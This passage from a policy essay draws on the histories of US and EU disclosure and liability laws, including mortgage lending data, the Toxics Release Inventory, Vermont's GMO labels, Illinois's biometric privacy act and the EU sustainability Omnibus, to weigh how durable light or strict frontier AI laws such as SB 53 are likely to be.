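The table summarises their six cases, with details from *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), a later book chapter by the same scholars.

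| Subject of disclosure | Organised users | Disclosers that gained | Result by the early 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances (1933–34) | Large investors, analysts | Companies with strong accounts | Improved, mostly after scandals |
| Mortgage lending (1975) | Community groups | Banks skilled at lending in poor areas | Improved in coverage, accuracy and use |
| Toxic releases (1986) | Environmental groups | Companies that cut pollution early | Coverage and use grew, accuracy stayed doubtful |
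| Food nutrients (1990) | Health charities, consumer groups | Makers of healthier food | Uneven, and dietary supplements largely escaped |
| Union finances (1959) | Almost none | None | Barely changed in 40 years |
| Hospital errors (proposed in 1999) | Divided | Few | Congress never passed it |

Mortgage lending is the best example in favour of starting with a light law. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 passed the Senate by 47 to 45, and at first it only required banks to disclose their loans by neighbourhood to people who asked at their offices. Congress created a central source for the data in 1980, and in 1989 it made lenders report the race, sex and income of applicants, including those they turned down. Community groups used the figures to bargain with banks, which pledged $8.8 billion to underserved areas between 1977 and 1991 and more than $1 trillion over the next nine years.

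Disclosure did not do this alone. Congress had already outlawed racial discrimination in lending in 1974, and in 1977 it required banks to serve the communities where they operated. Regulators could then hold a poor lending record against a bank that wanted to merge. The data mattered so much because people could use them under a stricter law.

The union law never had such users. It covered 13 million members, but the Labor Department answered only about 8,000 requests for union records in 1997, and most requesters were academics or business groups. When the Bush administration demanded much more detail in 2003, its support came from business interests outside the unions.

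*What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* concludes that a disclosure law improves most reliably when it has both organised users and some disclosers that benefit from it. If it has only the users, it is strengthened or weakened depending on who holds office. Companies usually see a benefit only once disclosure exists or looks inevitable, so their early opposition does not reliably predict their later position.

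### Why reforms hold or come apart

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and government purchasing rather than disclosure laws. The book's clearest example of failure is the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed dozens of tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. The coalition behind it broke up, and politicians of both parties undid much of the reform, without repealing it, by creating new tax breaks.

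Airline deregulation lasted. It abolished the federal agency that had controlled fares and routes, so airlines could no longer turn to that agency for protection, and they rebuilt their networks around the new rules. Patashnik gave the purchasing reforms of the 1990s a more mixed verdict, according to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008). Steve Kelman had led those reforms but still agreed with the argument of Patashnik's book, the IBM Center for The Business of Government reports.

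In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik said that durable policies create groups with a stake in keeping them, divide their opponents, and lead companies to make investments that are hard to reverse. A light law does little to prompt such investments. Most large AI developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect, so they would lose little if it disappeared.

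He also cited research by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a federal programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would change or end within the decade. Many federal programmes pay benefits that people would miss, so a law that only regulates companies may be more likely to change or end.

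Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that one party passed alone. But Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* cites evidence that laws stay in their original form longer if one party controlled the government when they passed. The Illinois audit law had both advantages, since Democrats controlled the state government and Republicans also voted for it. Both findings are about Congress, though, and may not apply to state legislatures.

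Patashnik and Weaver's *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020) argues that analysts should ask, before a policy passes, whether it will strengthen or undermine its own support. Patashnik's main warning sign is a policy that imposes large, immediate costs on a few and spreads its benefits widely. Frontier AI laws fit that description closely, and strict ones fit it better than light ones because they impose higher costs.

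### The Toxics Release Inventory, weakened and restored

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Factories have to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Manufacturers had lobbied to narrow the law, and even the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to run it, thought it burdensome. Companies could estimate their releases, and they reported how many pounds they released without saying how dangerous the chemicals were.

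The reports still embarrassed companies. Journalists ranked polluters, and firms such as Monsanto and 3M promised steep cuts. Reported releases fell by 45.5 percent between 1988 and 1999, although that figure is based on estimates that hardly anyone checked. The Clinton administration prioritized expanding the inventory, which by 2002 covered more than twice as many chemicals, along with power plants and mines.

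EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) then let more factories file a short form without detailed figures. For most chemicals, a factory qualified if it released no more than 2,000 pounds of the chemical in a year and its total waste of that chemical was no more than 5,000 pounds, according to *U.S. EPA Rescinds the TRI Burden Reduction Rule* by the environmental consultancy ALL4. The previous limit on total waste was 500 pounds. A plant that released 1,800 pounds of a solvent could therefore stop disclosing the amount to its neighbours. The EPA acted at the urging of parts of the small-business lobby, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Reverses Bush-Era Toxics Release Inventory Blackout* (2009).

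Twelve states sued over the 2006 rule, but Congress ended it. Senator Frank Lautenberg wrote a clause in the 2009 spending act that voided the rule and barred EPA from spending money on it (Crowell & Moring, *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data*, 2009). He had been one of the Toxics Release Inventory's main supporters in the Senate in 1986. EPA restored the earlier requirements on 27 April 2009, without asking for public comment because Congress had left it no discretion (EPA, 2009). The weaker rule had affected about two years of data.

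A Republican administration weakened the inventory, and a Democratic Congress and president restored it. This is what the theory predicts for a law supported mainly by organised users. The repair was probably easier because the agency had changed only its own rules. The statute was intact, and one paragraph could undo the damage. New York's AI office will also write rules that a later administration could loosen, but the main duties are in the statute itself.

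### Vermont's label, in force for four weeks

Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring food companies to label products made with genetic engineering. The law was light, requiring only a few words on the package and setting no safety standard, although a company that ignored it could owe $1,000 a day for each product. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect only once neighbouring states did the same, but Vermont's had a fixed start date of 1 July 2016.

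The food industry fought Vermont's labelling law in court and in Congress. The Grocery Manufacturers Association and other trade groups sued on free speech and other grounds, and in April 2015 a federal judge refused to block the law. That July the House passed a bill to bar states from requiring labels and leave labelling voluntary, but it stalled in the Senate the following March. Consumer groups, much of the organic food movement and Vermont's senators defended the state's law. Meanwhile, companies such as General Mills had begun labelling their products nationwide, because separate packages for one small state made no sense.

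Congress then passed a compromise, which President Obama signed on 29 July 2016. The law made disclosure compulsory but let companies use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. It overrode state labelling laws immediately but gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write the national rules. The department finished them in December 2018 and made them compulsory from January 2022. For more than five years, neither state nor federal law required American companies to label genetically engineered food. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, could open a similar but much shorter gap.

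The federal rules were also narrower because they exempted highly refined ingredients, such as many oils and sugars, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. A federal appeals court found that exemption unlawful in October 2025.

Congress replaced a mild state duty with an even milder national one, which is close to what critics of light AI laws fear. But the House had wanted no duty at all, and Vermont's approaching deadline probably pushed Congress to make labels compulsory rather than voluntary. National rules can also be strong. Food processors backed the 1990 nutrition law partly to escape conflicting state requirements, and that law put detailed figures on nearly every packaged food. The American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association had campaigned for it as a public health measure, which may have made it harder to weaken.

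### Illinois's biometric law and its private suits

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act goes beyond disclosure. A company must publish a policy on how long it keeps fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Before collecting the data, it must also tell people in writing what it collects and get their written consent. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

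Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act drew little attention for seven years. Then lawyers began filing class actions, and in 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case over face recognition in photographs.

Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but allowed only its attorney general to enforce it. The state filed its first suit in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and settled it for $1.4 billion two years later. A public enforcer can therefore win more than private lawyers do, but the first case came 13 years after the law passed. SB 53 could face similar delays because its civil penalties also depend on one office.

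Technology companies, employers and business groups repeatedly asked Illinois legislators to weaken the act, but most of the proposed changes failed. Privacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois defended it, as did plaintiffs' lawyers. The lawyers earn fees from cases brought under the act, which gives them the kind of stake that Patashnik thinks makes policies last.

The one that passed followed a court ruling that greatly increased what companies could owe under the act. In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a company violated the act with every scan. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. A worker who clocked in and out by fingerprint 2,500 times could in theory have claimed $2.5 million. The court noted that judges could award less, and it invited the legislature to look at the question.

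Legislators responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, so that worker's claim would fall to $1,000 or $5,000. The amendment also confirmed that companies can obtain consent electronically, but it left the consent duty and the right to sue unchanged. Federal judges then disagreed about whether the new limit applied to suits already under way.

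The act shows that a liability law can last. It probably survived partly because it went unnoticed in its first years, when it cost companies nothing and they had little reason to fight it. Companies would notice a strict frontier AI law from the start.

### The EU's sustainability rules, cut together

In the EU, legislators weakened a disclosure law and a stricter law in a single package. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required companies to publish information about their effects on people and the environment. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 required the largest companies to find and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed cutting back both laws in the first of a series of packages called Omnibuses, and legislators agreed on the final cuts that December.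 A later Omnibus amended the AI Act.

| Subject | Original directives | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must report | About 50,000, mostly with more than 250 staff | Those with more than 1,000 staff and €450 million in sales |
| Companies with due diligence duties | More than 1,000 staff and €450 million in sales | More than 5,000 staff and €1.5 billion in sales |
| Start of due diligence | In stages from 2027 | 2029 |
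| Civil liability for poor due diligence | Common EU rule | Left to national law |
| Climate transition plans | Required | Dropped |

Business federations had complained about the cost for years, and their case became stronger as European leaders worried about competitiveness. The leaders of Germany and France called for scrapping the due diligence directive, and the United States and Qatar objected to it. Environmental and human rights groups, many investors, and some large companies asked the EU to keep the rules. The companies, including Unilever and Nestlé, had already spent money preparing for them.

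Disclosure rules fared no better than due diligence rules, measured by how many companies ended up exempt. The disclosure rules were light only in that they set no standard of conduct. They required companies to report hundreds of separate pieces of information, and tens of thousands of companies would have had to start publishing such reports.

The due diligence directive lost more of its substance, including its common liability rule, and has not yet applied to any company. The largest listed companies had already begun reporting, and most of them must continue. The companies released from reporting were mainly ones that had not started, which fits Patashnik's point about investments that are hard to reverse.

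### What is different about frontier AI

The older laws covered thousands of factories or banks, or nearly every packaged food, while SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a handful of companies. It therefore matters more when one company breaks with the rest of the industry, as Anthropic did over SB 53 and OpenAI did over the Illinois audits. But the people who benefit from frontier AI laws are harder to organise than people who live beside a chemical plant or have been refused a loan by their bank.

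Private suits would also work differently under frontier AI laws. Illinois's biometric act gave a worker grounds to sue every time an employer scanned a finger without consent. A developer that skips a safety test may hurt nobody, so a right to sue for harm would go unused until a disaster, too late to prevent it. Legislators could instead let people sue over the violation itself, as the biometric act does, but they would have to decide who counts as a victim of a missing test.

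AI also differs from these fields in speed. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power over accounting standards in 1934, but the board that set them with real authority was created almost 40 years later. It took 14 years for mortgage disclosures to show which applicants banks were turning away. AI developers release new models every few months, and SB 53's definition of an incident already looked too narrow in its first year. A frontier law could become obsolete long before the end of its vulnerable first decade.

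Crises improved the older laws, and they also come faster in AI. California's panel recommended wider incident reports four months after the Hugging Face attack, whereas investors in the 1960s waited most of a decade for better disclosure about corporate mergers. If legislators act on the panel's proposals, the cycle that Fung and colleagues describe will have taken less than two years.

The largest difference between these fields and frontier AI may be secrecy. The older laws succeeded when outsiders could compare numbers, such as pounds of a chemical or the share of loans a bank refused. Safety frameworks are mostly prose, companies can redact them, and risk limits may mean different things in different frameworks. Trade secrets limited disclosure in older fields too, but frontier developers also have a safety reason to withhold information, because details of how a model could help build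 a weapon might help someone build it.

The nearest precedent is a failed proposal for reporting hospital errors. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that such errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. It proposed that hospitals report deaths and serious injuries publicly but keep reports of near misses confidential so that staff would speak up. Doctors' and hospitals' associations, fearing lawsuits and damage to their reputations, blocked the public reporting requirement in Congress.

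California requires AI developers to report incidents, but the reports are confidential, so groups such as Encode cannot use them to single out a company the way community groups singled out banks. The officials who can read the reports would have to do that.
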